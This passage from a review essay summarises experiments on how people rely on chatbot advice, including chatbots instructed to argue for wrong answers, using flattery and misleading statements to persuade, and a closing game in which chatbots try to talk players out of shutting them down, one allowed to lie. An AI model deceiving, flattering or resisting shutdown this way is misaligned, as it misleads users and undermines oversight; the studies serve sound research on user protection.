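Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more of the faulty puzzles were not significantly less confident.

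The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who opened the chatbot at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. These hurried users therefore did much better than unhurried people working alone when the chatbot was right, and much worse when it was wrong.

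In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty advice they had asked for, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. Their accuracy on puzzles with a faulty chatbot rose from 30.7% to 45.5%, still below the 64.2% they scored on a puzzle without a chatbot. The rewards and feedback always came together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

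### What the follow rates measure

One can calculate discrimination (d′) and acceptance bias (c) from how often people followed correct and faulty advice. The calculation counts people as accepting the advice whenever they gave the chatbot's answer.

| Experiment and group | Followed correct advice | Followed faulty advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
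| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

On this reading, participants in the first experiment could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but their tendency to accept whatever the chatbot offered was far stronger. Those under time pressure followed faulty advice slightly more often than correct advice, though the difference between the hurried and unhurried groups was not statistically significant. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which may have contributed to the reversal. Rewards and feedback seem to have made people much better at telling good advice from bad.

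But people can give the same answer as the chatbot without having followed its advice. Someone who works out on their own that the ball costs 5 cents will agree with a correct chatbot and disagree with a faulty one. The faulty chatbot also gave the wrong answer that people tend to reach on their own, so a participant who had already settled on 10 cents counts as following bad advice that didn't influence them.

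The third experiment shows how much this could matter. Suppose that everyone ignored the chatbot and that every wrong answer was the tempting one. People in the group without rewards solved 42.4% of puzzles on their own, so they would match a correct chatbot 42.4% of the time and a faulty one 57.6% of the time, for a d′ of −0.38. In the rewarded group, the rates would be 64.2% and 35.8%, for a d′ of 0.73. Better puzzle-solving alone would raise d′ by 1.11, more than the increase of 0.91 calculated from Shaw and Nave's figures.

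The chatbot's accuracy strongly affected people's own accuracy, so they did not ignore it. Solving the puzzle is a good way to catch a wrong answer, but someone who asks a chatbot because they can't work out the answer can't do that. A high d′ on these puzzles may therefore not carry over to that situation.

The same problem affects Shaw and Nave's measure of "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across the experiments, people who consulted a faulty chatbot gave the same final answer as the chatbot in 73.2% of cases, and Shaw and Nave count all of these as surrender. Some of those people may have scrutinised the answer and found it convincing, or made the mistake before they asked. The 14-point fall in accuracy is better evidence of harm because it compares randomly assigned groups.

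### Who followed the faulty chatbot

After the puzzles, participants rated their trust in AI on a three-item scale. They also completed a short questionnaire on need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) and a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (reasoning with unfamiliar problems). The table shows the coefficients from the first experiment for a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait. A positive coefficient means the outcome was more common among people higher in the trait, and the number in brackets is the factor by which the odds change.

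| Trait | Opening the chatbot | Following faulty advice | Answering correctly despite a faulty chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 0.50 (1.64) | 1.25 (3.47) | −1.03 (0.36) |
| Need for cognition | −0.43 (0.65) | −0.30 (0.74), not significant | 0.62 (1.86) |
| Fluid intelligence | −0.36 (0.70), not significant | −1.49 (0.23) | 0.67 (1.96) |

For someone who would otherwise follow faulty advice 80% of the time, multiplying the odds by 3.47 raises the rate to about 93%. People with more trust also opened the chatbot more often, so they saw more bad advice in addition to accepting a larger share of it.

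Trust predicted following the chatbot more consistently than need for cognition or fluid intelligence did. In the second experiment, trust again predicted it (a coefficient of 0.92), but the other two did not. When Shaw and Nave pooled the experiments, more trusting people had a wider gap in accuracy between puzzles where the chatbot was correct and puzzles where it was faulty. The gap was narrower for people with a higher need for cognition or higher fluid intelligence. People with a high need for cognition also resisted persuasion best in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

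Participants rated their trust only after using the chatbot, so the ratings may partly reflect what happened during the task. Participants who solved a puzzle and saw the chatbot get it wrong might have reported less trust as a result. Those who missed the error might have reported more trust, because they had agreed with the chatbot on almost every puzzle. Either reaction would link low trust to correct answers, even if participants' initial trust had no effect on their answers.

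### Why trust predicts less in other studies

Trust also predicted reliance and over-reliance in earlier studies that *The Decision to Verify* cites. The link looks weaker, though, in experiments that measured trust before the conversation. Costello and colleagues found a link when they pooled promoting and debunking conversations, but it did not appear consistently in their first three experiments.

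*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied debunking with more data, pooling three experiments with 2,594 people who already believed a conspiracy theory. Before describing the theory, participants rated their general trust in AI from 1 to 7. Some then talked with a chatbot that argued against their theory, and others talked with one about an unrelated topic.

When chatbots argued against conspiracy theories, each extra point of trust in AI added 2.13 points to the debunking effect. The effect was still 10.7 points among people one standard deviation below average in trust, so people did not need to trust AI to be persuaded by it. Because the chatbots were debunking conspiracy theories, the result concerns persuasion in general and not specifically being misled.

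Danry and colleagues report that trust did not significantly increase the persuasive effect of deceptive explanations. However, they tested a narrower question, whether trust mattered more with an explanation than with a bare "true" or "false" label. With a deceptive label alone, more trusting people did believe false headlines more, by 0.38 points on the five-point scale for each standard deviation of trust. This is a large difference, since the average effect of such a label was 0.71 points.

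The table compares these results. The entry for *Just the Facts* is based on an assumed standard deviation of 1.6 points of trust, inferred from the results for a nearly identical question in Costello and colleagues' experiments on promoting conspiracy theories.

| Study | When participants rated trust | Outcome | Difference per standard deviation of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | After the puzzles | Following faulty advice | Odds 3.5 times as high |
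| Danry and colleagues | After the headlines | Belief added by a deceptive label on a false headline | 0.38 points, compared with an average effect of 0.71 |
| Costello and colleagues | Before the conversation | Gap between promoting and debunking | 5.4 points, compared with an average gap of about 25 in the first two experiments |
| *Just the Facts* | Before the conversation | Fall in belief after debunking | About 3.4 points, compared with an average effect of about 14 |

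In the two studies that measured trust beforehand, a difference of one standard deviation in trust changed the chatbot's effect by about a fifth to a quarter. In Danry and colleagues' study, which measured trust afterwards, it changed the effect by about half. Shaw and Nave's result also looks large, although it is in odds, which can't be compared directly with belief points. This is the pattern to expect if using the AI changes how much people say they trust it. But the four studies differ in many other ways, so they can't establish that the pattern is due to when trust was measured.

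The questions about trust also differed. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that trust can be dispositional (a general tendency), situational or learned through experience. The single item in the conspiracy experiments mostly measures a general attitude, whereas Danry and colleagues asked six questions about the ability, good intentions and integrity of the AI that had just given the feedback. People's opinion of a particular adviser should predict their reliance on it better than their opinion of AI in general, even if timing had no effect.

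Trust may also have mattered more in Shaw and Nave's experiments because participants could choose whether to open the chatbot. In their second experiment, people who used it at least twice scored about a point higher on trust than those who used it once or never (4.44 against 3.45). In the conspiracy experiments, everyone assigned to a chatbot had to talk with it, so trust couldn't affect reliance by changing whether people used it. People who strongly distrust AI may also be less willing to join a study that involves talking to it. If strong distrust is what protects people, as Hovland and Weiss's experiment suggested, a sample with few such people would show only a weak link between trust and being misled.

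The tasks gave people different amounts of information to judge. A long conversation about a conspiracy theory contains many arguments, but a label with no explanation leaves users with little to go on except their opinion of the source. According to the elaboration likelihood model, this is when trust should matter most. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a short explanation, so its answers fall somewhere in between.

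### Changing trust before a misleading article

These links with trust are all correlations. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tried to change trust itself in two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Participants read a one-sided ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The researchers chose this topic because most people have heard of it but know few details.

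In the first experiment, one group read the article under ChatGPT's name and another read it under the name of a human author, "Alex Kennedy". A control group read about a retiring radio host instead. Three further groups read the ChatGPT version with an addition:

- A trust boost before the article described the wealth of data behind AI systems and the safeguards that companies build in.
- An inoculation before the article explained that AI can repeat human biases and produce false claims.
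- A disclaimer after the article repeated ChatGPT's own notice that it "can make mistakes".

Participants then rated seven statements about the theory, such as whether corporate tax cuts would ultimately benefit all of society, and eight statements about their trust in AI-generated information. The study used agreement with the theory to measure reliance on the misinformation.

The article made people agree more with the theory, whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a person. Only the inoculation changed trust, lowering it by about 0.43 standard deviations. Reliance on the article fell by about 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The boost did not raise trust, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if people trusted AI more.

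Spearing and colleagues wondered whether inoculated readers had become suspicious but knew too little economics to find the flaws. Their second experiment used a new article that cited invented experts and statistics, such as a fictional professor's conference paper reporting a 30% rise in innovation after tax breaks. It also tested a debunking message shown after the article. The message told people that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised criticisms of the theory.

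| Experiment | Addition to the article | Fall in trust | Fall in reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Inoculation | 0.43 | 0.07, not significant |
| Second | Inoculation | 0.38 | 0.25, not significant |
| Second | Debunking | Not significant | 0.36 |
| Second | Both | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The figures show differences from the ChatGPT article on its own, in standard deviations. The paper reports the falls in reliance of 0.25 and 0.36 in the second experiment, and the other figures are estimates from its test statistics.

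Lower trust was therefore not enough to reduce reliance significantly, and debunking reduced reliance without significantly lowering trust. But debunking was not significantly better than inoculation in a direct comparison. Readers who received both relied on the article least. Their reliance no longer differed significantly from that of people who had never read it, though the evidence that the two groups were the same is weak.

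These results are stronger evidence against a large effect of trust than against a small one. With about 100 people per group, each estimate has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 standard deviations. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a difference of one standard deviation in trust appeared to change the chatbot's effect by about a fifth. If trust works the same way here, lowering it by 0.4 standard deviations would weaken the article's effect by less than a tenth, or about 0.06 standard deviations. Spearing and colleagues would have needed thousands of participants to detect a change that small.

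The experiments' measures also limit what they show. Participants read one article instead of talking with a chatbot, and someone can favour tax cuts for reasons unrelated to the article. The trust questions were about AI-generated information in general, so inoculated readers may have become warier of AI without becoming warier of the article they read.

Experiments that changed people's view of the source in other ways point in the same direction. When Cheng and colleagues told people that a human had written a reply about a personal conflict, readers trusted it more but judged the conflict no differently. In *Just the Facts*, the researchers warned some participants that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 9.1 points with the warning and 10.9 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade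 people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The comparisons could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so the warning may still have had a modest effect.

### Advice that replaced "I don't know"

Most of these experiments recorded which answer people gave or how strongly they believed something, but users can also protect themselves by admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, because the language model they used almost always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

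In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it for advice. In a replication that used stored wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the next three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and received nothing for declining.

| How people got the advice | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
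|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Paying people with access to AI made them more accurate, and they asked for its advice less often. But even when mistakes cost money, people with AI declined far less often than people without it.

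When the advice appeared automatically and nobody was paid, the share of wrong answers rose from 38% to 92%. About 34 points of that increase came from people declining fewer questions. The other 20 came from a fall in correct answers, so some people must have given up an answer that they knew or would have guessed correctly.

With AI, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 without payment, and from 37.7 to 73.5 with payment. People who declined to answer presumably reported little confidence, but this can explain only a small part of the rise. Even if everyone who declined in the unpaid group without AI had reported zero, the remaining answers would have averaged about 36.

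Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Under the payment rule, someone with probability p of being right earns 20p − 10 cents on average by answering, so answering pays whenever p is above 50%. People with AI were 73.5% confident on average, so they had good reason to answer. People without AI were only 37.7% confident on average but declined just 21% of the time, so many of them probably answered when they should have declined. On these figures, the AI harmed people mainly by making them too confident, and they acted reasonably given that confidence.

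Trust could explain the increase in confidence, but the researchers did not measure it. They also suggest that a ready answer may make it feel easier to commit to one, or that fluent wording may suppress the doubt that would make someone pause. Because the advice was almost always wrong, the experiments can't show whether people would have accepted correct advice more often. The three newer models that the researchers checked often answered most of the film questions correctly, but all failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

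## Whether users learn which assistant to trust from repeated advice

People who follow a chatbot's wrong answer may become warier of the next one if they discover the mistake. Over many questions, regular users could then learn how far to rely on the chatbot. Psychologists study this kind of learning with the judge-adviser method, in which a participant (the judge) answers a question, receives advice and then gives a final answer. For numerical questions, *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes the usual measure, which is the percentage of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the judge moves. Someone who dates an event to 1800, hears 1780 and settles on 1795 has given the advice a weight of 25%.

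People tend to give advice too little weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that participants gave advice less weight than their own opinions. Participants also formed a view of each adviser quickly, and advisers seemed to lose a good reputation more easily than they gained one. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, found that people gave advice more weight when the task was hard or the adviser was an expert.

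Jones and colleagues adapted the method to chatbots in four experiments, replacing brief advice with open conversation.

### One participant's session

In the first experiment, psychology students began by answering 30 two-option questions and rating their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. For example, they had to say which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward). They got 49% of the questions right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

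The experimenters' software then picks five questions based on the student's answers. The student had answered the first four very confidently, two of them correctly and two incorrectly. The student discusses each one with "an advisor" for up to five minutes, although the average conversation lasted just over one minute. The advisor is GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer. The student is told in the instructions that the advisor "may not always be correct", but not that it is an AI.

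An assistant that is always right supports the student's two correct answers and argues against the two incorrect ones. One that is always wrong does the reverse, and a third is right half the time. Each agrees with the student twice. After each conversation, the student answers the question again, and students assigned to receive feedback then learn the correct answer.

The fifth conversation is the test. The assistant always argues against the student's answer to a question the student was very unsure about. About half of the students had answered correctly, so the assistant was right about half the time on this question, whatever its record. Students then rate the assistant in an exit survey.

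### What changed when people learned the correct answers

The first experiment gave feedback to 123 students, and the second gave none to another 128. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded students on the final question and how much it changed their confidence.

| Assistant's record | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback | Confidence shift, with feedback | Confidence shift, without feedback |
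|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 48 points | 46 points |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | 30 points | 43 points |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 19 points | 45 points |

When people received feedback, they relied less on the assistant that had always been wrong than on the one that had always been right. Without feedback, an assistant's record made no detectable difference to how much people relied on it. An assistant that had argued for four wrong answers in a row persuaded almost nine people in ten.

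Even with feedback, the always-wrong assistant changed people's answers more often than chance. Jones and colleagues put chance at about 40%, based on how sure people were at the start, reasoning that someone with no confidence in an answer would switch half the time anyway. On two-option questions, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can choose the other answer. Few participants seem to have done this. Across all three groups, accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

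The third experiment made persuasion harder. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer to a final question that the 420 students had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The researchers assigned feedback at random, so differences between the earlier two groups of students could not explain the results. Some students received a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The table gives the share who gave up their correct answer.

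| Format | Always right, with feedback | Always wrong, with feedback | Always right, no feedback | Always wrong, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

The result again depended on feedback. The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what learning would produce. Only about 3% of people would have switched by chance.

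The assistant's record also mattered when it sent only hints, so participants may have learned how often its answers were right without forming any bond with it. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between conversations and hints in how much a good record raised the rate of persuasion, but the benefit for confidence, the secondary measure, was larger in conversations.

The null results do not rule out some learning without feedback. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a margin of error of about 13 points on the one-point gap in the second experiment, and about 20 points on the ten-point gap in the third. Without feedback, any benefit of a good record was still probably much smaller than the 46-point difference found with feedback in the third experiment.

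### Human advisers with the same record

In the fourth experiment, some online participants received advice from GPT-5 and others from another participant. Each adviser had an assigned answer to defend, and everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser supported what the participant already thought, participants agreed with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with the participant in the first conversation, the rates were 83% for GPT-5 and 50% for human advisers.

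On the final question, a good record helped only the AI:

| Adviser | Right on all four earlier questions | Right on two of four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

The six-point difference for human advisers was not significant. Participants estimated that GPT-5 and humans with good records had made similarly few errors, but said they would be more likely to follow GPT-5's advice in a real situation (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for the humans).

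The quality of the explanations may account for this. Human advisers often had to defend answers they didn't understand. Even when the assigned answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One human adviser wrote that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Users could learn from feedback that such an adviser had given the right answer, but the explanation gave them little reason to rely on that adviser next time.

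Believing that the adviser was a machine does not seem to explain the AI's advantage. About half of the people advised by a human thought they had been talking to an AI, and they were not clearly easier or harder to persuade than the others.

### Whether trust is lost or earned

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and "is lost rather than gained". By trust they mean reliance here, since they collected trust ratings only at the end. People without feedback relied on the assistant about as much as people who had seen it proved right four times, although the researchers had expected people to be cautious until it proved itself. In the first experiment, the share of disagreements in which the always-wrong assistant persuaded participants fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth.

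The fourth experiment tested directly whether a good record increased reliance. GPT-5's success rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, which was not a significant change. But this comparison was biased against finding an effect, because GPT-5 argued for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last. When the comparison used only first conversations in which the assigned answer was true or false at random, success rose from 74% to 90%, which was just significant.

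The third experiment suggests more strongly that people can learn to rely on an assistant that gives good advice. An assistant that was always right persuaded 67% of people who received feedback and 38% of those who didn't. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but with roughly 50 people in each group, a 29-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback also showed participants that they had been wrong about two questions they felt sure of, which may have made them more willing to defer.

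Proof that an assistant has been accurate can therefore make people easier to mislead later. The first two experiments could hardly show this effect, because people were so unsure of the final answer that the assistant persuaded about 90% of them without any proof. When people had a firm answer of their own, confirmation that the assistant's earlier advice was good made them much more likely to be misled, and most of them gave up a correct answer.

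### An assistant that people rated unreliable and still followed

Participants in the first experiment gave the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 when asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. The always-right assistant got 4.1. Yet 61% had just adopted the always-wrong assistant's answer to the final question.

Part of this gap comes from the study's design. Participants were only about 21% confident about the final question, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer. They also rated the assistant after learning whether its last answer was correct, and some had just found out that it had misled them again. Still, the low rating shows that people can form a poor opinion of an assistant without having refused its advice.

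Without feedback, participants in the second experiment rated the always-right assistant as incorrect less often than the other two, at 3.0 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale. But they followed all three about equally often.

*Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness* tested advice spoken aloud by animated, computer-generated faces. People rated some faces as much more trustworthy than others, but here too the difference had little effect on their judgements in the task.

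### Mistaken, or instructed to mislead

People who recognised that the assistant was unreliable could not say why. In the first experiment's exit survey, participants rated out of 7 how likely it was that the assistant "had incorrect information" or made errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. The average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 for the always-wrong assistant, and both were 4.9 for the assistant that was right half the time.

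The researchers had instructed the assistant to defend each wrong answer, and Jones and colleagues note that the model could answer the questions correctly without that instruction. They conclude that people may mistake a system working against them for one that just makes mistakes.

This conclusion is less certain because the survey listed the two explanations as separate items, so participants did not have to choose between them. Someone who was sure that the assistant had been told to mislead them could reasonably agree that it "had incorrect information" too. A question that made people choose one explanation would be a better test. Every wrong answer in these experiments was assigned, so it would also help to compare an assistant that gives wrong answers by mistake with one instructed to give the same answers.

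Without feedback, participants did not clearly identify the deception in their ratings either. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant as less likely to have made errors than the one that was right half the time (4.1 compared with 4.9). In the third, they rated the always-wrong assistant as more deceptive than the always-right one, but only when they had conversed with it.

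### When the truth had an advantage

On the final questions of the first two experiments, the assistant's false claims were no less convincing than true ones. Such a difference might have helped users detect a bad assistant without feedback. In the first experiment, the assistant persuaded 82% of people when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. But in participants' first conversations, about answers they felt sure of, true claims persuaded them 84% of the time and false ones 57%.

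To find out whether confidence explained the difference, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments. In each, the AI disagreed with the participant, and the truth of its answer was unrelated to its earlier record. Their statistical model gives these rates of persuasion:

| Participant's initial confidence | AI argues for the true answer | AI argues for the false answer | Truth advantage |
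|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Among people who were right, those who were confident were much harder to persuade than those who were unsure. Confidence made less difference among people who were wrong. A likely reason is that people who are confidently right often know something that contradicts the chatbot's argument, whereas those who are confidently wrong know less that would counter a good explanation.

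This helps explain why chatbots had no clear truth advantage in the experiments on conspiracy theories, which recruited only undecided people. It also partly supports Mercier's view that people evaluate arguments well when they have something to evaluate them with. But the protection covers few answers. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about one initial answer in nine was both correct and held that firmly.

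The advantage also depended on conversation. In the third experiment, among people who received hints without feedback, the assistant won 25% of the time with true answers and 32% with false ones. Something in the conversation therefore seems to have exposed weaknesses in the false answers, which were not simply less plausible at first sight.

The AI advisers sometimes exposed a false answer themselves by conceding. They did so in 8% of conversations where they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 where they had to defend a true one. The hardest case was a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. When GPT-4.5 had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, instead of the correct day 9, it conceded 54% of the time.

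Excluding conversations in which the chatbot conceded left the overall truth advantage just short of statistical significance but strengthened its link with people's confidence. Concessions therefore don't explain why confident people resisted false claims better. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 never conceded, and its truth advantage (78% against 63%) also just missed significance.

Human advisers in that experiment won 65% of the time when arguing for true answers and 33% when arguing for false ones. The gap was widest when they had to argue against their own original answer, with 74% for true answers and 26% for false ones. People seem to find it hard to make a good case for something they think is false. Listeners may not get that clue from a chatbot that can argue fluently for either side.

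### Why rejecting false claims did not lead to distrust

The truth advantage in the early conversations should have given people without feedback a reason to doubt the always-wrong assistant. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the second experiment, it persuaded them 53% of the time, compared with 83% for the always-right assistant. In the third experiment, the rates were 48% and 81%. But on the final question, people followed both assistants about equally often.

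Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to decide that the assistant was unreliable. Another explanation is that, by design, the always-wrong assistant also supported two of the participant's own mistakes, which looked like good advice without feedback. If participants kept the answers it supported, then in the second experiment it would have agreed with their final answers on about 3.1 of the four questions on average, compared with 3.7 for the always-right assistant. Both assistants would therefore have seemed right most of the time to participants.

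Participants also could not have learned anything by comparing the assistants' answers with their own initial ones. They were right on exactly half of the four questions, and at that rate, how often an adviser agrees with someone is no guide to its accuracy. They were also highly confident in their wrong answers, so giving more weight to answers they felt sure of would not have helped much. The only useful evidence was in the assistants' arguments, and participants did not learn enough from those to change what they did.

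### Flattery, effortful thinking and expertise

A language model labeled the tactics used in all 3,563 conversations. When the AI disagreed with a participant, flattery such as "you're really sharp" was associated with 1.55 times the odds of success. The AI might have been complimenting people who had started to agree, so a second analysis covered only its opening message and controlled for what the participant had written first. Flattery in that message was associated with 2.49 times the odds of success.

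Flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may have been a sign of an easy conversation. It was not essential to persuasion, because GPT-5 persuaded most people while using flattery in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

Misleading statements were also associated with success, at about 1.5 times the odds. The AI almost never used them without also making false statements, unlike the chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories under an accuracy instruction. This may partly reflect how tactics were labelled, since the list of deceptive tactics included repeating the assigned answer when it was false. Phrases such as "I get why you'd think that, but" were associated with failure, possibly only because the participant was already resisting.

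People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Persuasion rose by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation lower that participants scored on need for cognition, a small effect compared with that of feedback. The measure had only three items, including "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much".

Participants who had studied physics, logic or probability initially got more questions on those subjects right, but they were no harder to persuade. The selection of questions could have hidden an advantage, because everyone discussed questions matched to their own confidence and, in most of the experiments, initially got about half of them wrong. Experts therefore had little chance to benefit from their main protection, which is knowing more of the answers. Participants rated their own expertise as advanced in only 3% of ratings.

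Expertise in AI may not help much either. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, asked 175 adults to compare crowd sizes and identify similar-looking animals with the help of machine recommendations. Participants trusted incorrect recommendations even on tasks they usually got right by themselves, and even if they knew a lot about machine learning.

### Experiments in which people learned without feedback

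Jones and colleagues had expected people to learn something without feedback, because participants in earlier judge-adviser experiments did. In one of these, Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to guess the year of historical events and gave them an adviser's estimate with a range around it. People could tell that an adviser was unsure from a very wide range, or ignorant from a guess of 1450 for the signing of the US constitution. A close guess might also have helped them remember the year. An answer to a two-option question contains much less information, and a chatbot can explain away an answer that looks implausible.

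Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, used questions with two options but gave people far more practice. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for less than a fifth of a second and judged which held more. On each trial, one of four recorded advisers then gave an opinion. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%, and each appeared about 100 times. Half the volunteers heard a tone when their final answer was wrong.

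The more accurate advisers had more influence in both groups, and feedback made no significant difference. Participants could have recognized the better advisers by how often the advice agreed with their own answers. The task was set so that people were right about 71% of the time, so they should have agreed with the better advisers on about 62% of trials and with the worse ones on about 54%. That difference is small, but people had 100 encounters in which to notice it. In the chatbot experiments, participants had four conversations before the test, and agreement was the same for every assistant.

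In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy. Some advisers were often right but agreed less with the participant, while others agreed often but tended to share the participant's mistakes. Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and the ratings showed no effect of accuracy. Both agreement and accuracy affected how much advisers influenced people's answers, but agreement mattered more. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, although people still preferred advisers who agreed with them.

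A third experiment used three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but differed in when they agreed. Without feedback, participants gave the highest trust ratings to the adviser who tended to agree with them when they were confident, though the lead over one of the other two was not significant. With feedback, they trusted that adviser least.

These results make the chatbot findings less surprising. People without feedback seem to judge advisers largely by how often the advisers agree with them, and on which answers. When Jones and colleagues removed both clues, people no longer learned which advisers to trust.

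Outside the laboratory, assistants will often differ in how much they agree with users, and this may lead people to trust the wrong one. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, ran nine experiments in which people could choose their adviser. Without feedback, people could tell accurate from inaccurate advice to some extent, but they leaned toward advisers who agreed with them. When they had to choose between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one, nearly all chose the accurate one if they had feedback, but their preferences varied widely if they did not. An agreeable chatbot could therefore gain users' trust by repeating their mistakes.

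This is a problem for accounts in which experience gradually corrects trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), for instance, describes a cycle in which people use a chatbot, see how it performs and adjust their trust. This cycle can correct trust only if people recognise the chatbot's errors.

### Students, rewards and a single sitting

The evidence that people don't learn without feedback comes entirely from psychology students at one US university, whose average age was about 21. Participants in the fourth experiment were older adults recruited online, and all of them received feedback. That experiment supports the finding that people adjust when they learn the answers, but it cannot show what older adults would do without feedback.

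The students earned nothing extra for correct answers. A bonus might have made them examine the chatbot's arguments more closely, although people with money at stake still followed a great deal of wrong advice in the experiments on puzzles and films.

The large shifts in belief may not carry over to other settings. In the first two experiments, the assistant always opposed an answer that people barely believed, which left room for large shifts. On the earlier questions without feedback, where the assistant sometimes agreed with participants, confidence shifted toward its position by 23 points on average. People may also defer more readily on physics puzzles than on politics or personal matters. The researchers measured beliefs immediately afterwards, so the shifts might not have lasted.

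Each participant had five short conversations in one sitting, whereas regular users may have hundreds over months or years. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reports that researchers still lack a standard way to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions. More conversations would give users more chances to catch contradictions, but users could also get used to accepting answers. Real feedback is rarely as clear as it was in these experiments. The effects of a bad diet tip may take months to appear, and a job application may fail for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's advice.

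## Whether users notice that a chatbot is deceiving them

Users who never learn the correct answers could still protect themselves by noticing deception as it happens. This can involve three different abilities. Suppose a chatbot recommends a savings account and wrongly adds that a rival bank has stopped taking new customers. A user who has just joined the rival bank can spot the false claim. Another may notice that the chatbot keeps bringing up the same bank whatever the question, and conclude that it is a biased source. A third may infer intent and conclude that someone has set up the chatbot to sell this account.

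Users can spot a false claim without recognizing that the chatbot is deceiving them, because they may put it down to a mistake. They can also sense a bias without finding anything false. Most studies measure only one of these abilities, and the results depend partly on how much the researchers tell people beforehand.

### When people know that one chatbot may lie

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game that visitors played at a science festival in Italy. Each player reads a case file, for example about an offensive email sent from a festival's account, and questions two chatbot suspects. Both run on GPT-4.1 and are instructed to persuade the player not to shut them down. One must always tell the truth, while the other may lie at any point. After asking each chatbot up to four questions, the player decides which one to shut down. Being suspicious of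 both doesn't help with this choice, so the game measures how well players can tell the two apart, with little influence from their general tendency to believe what they are told.

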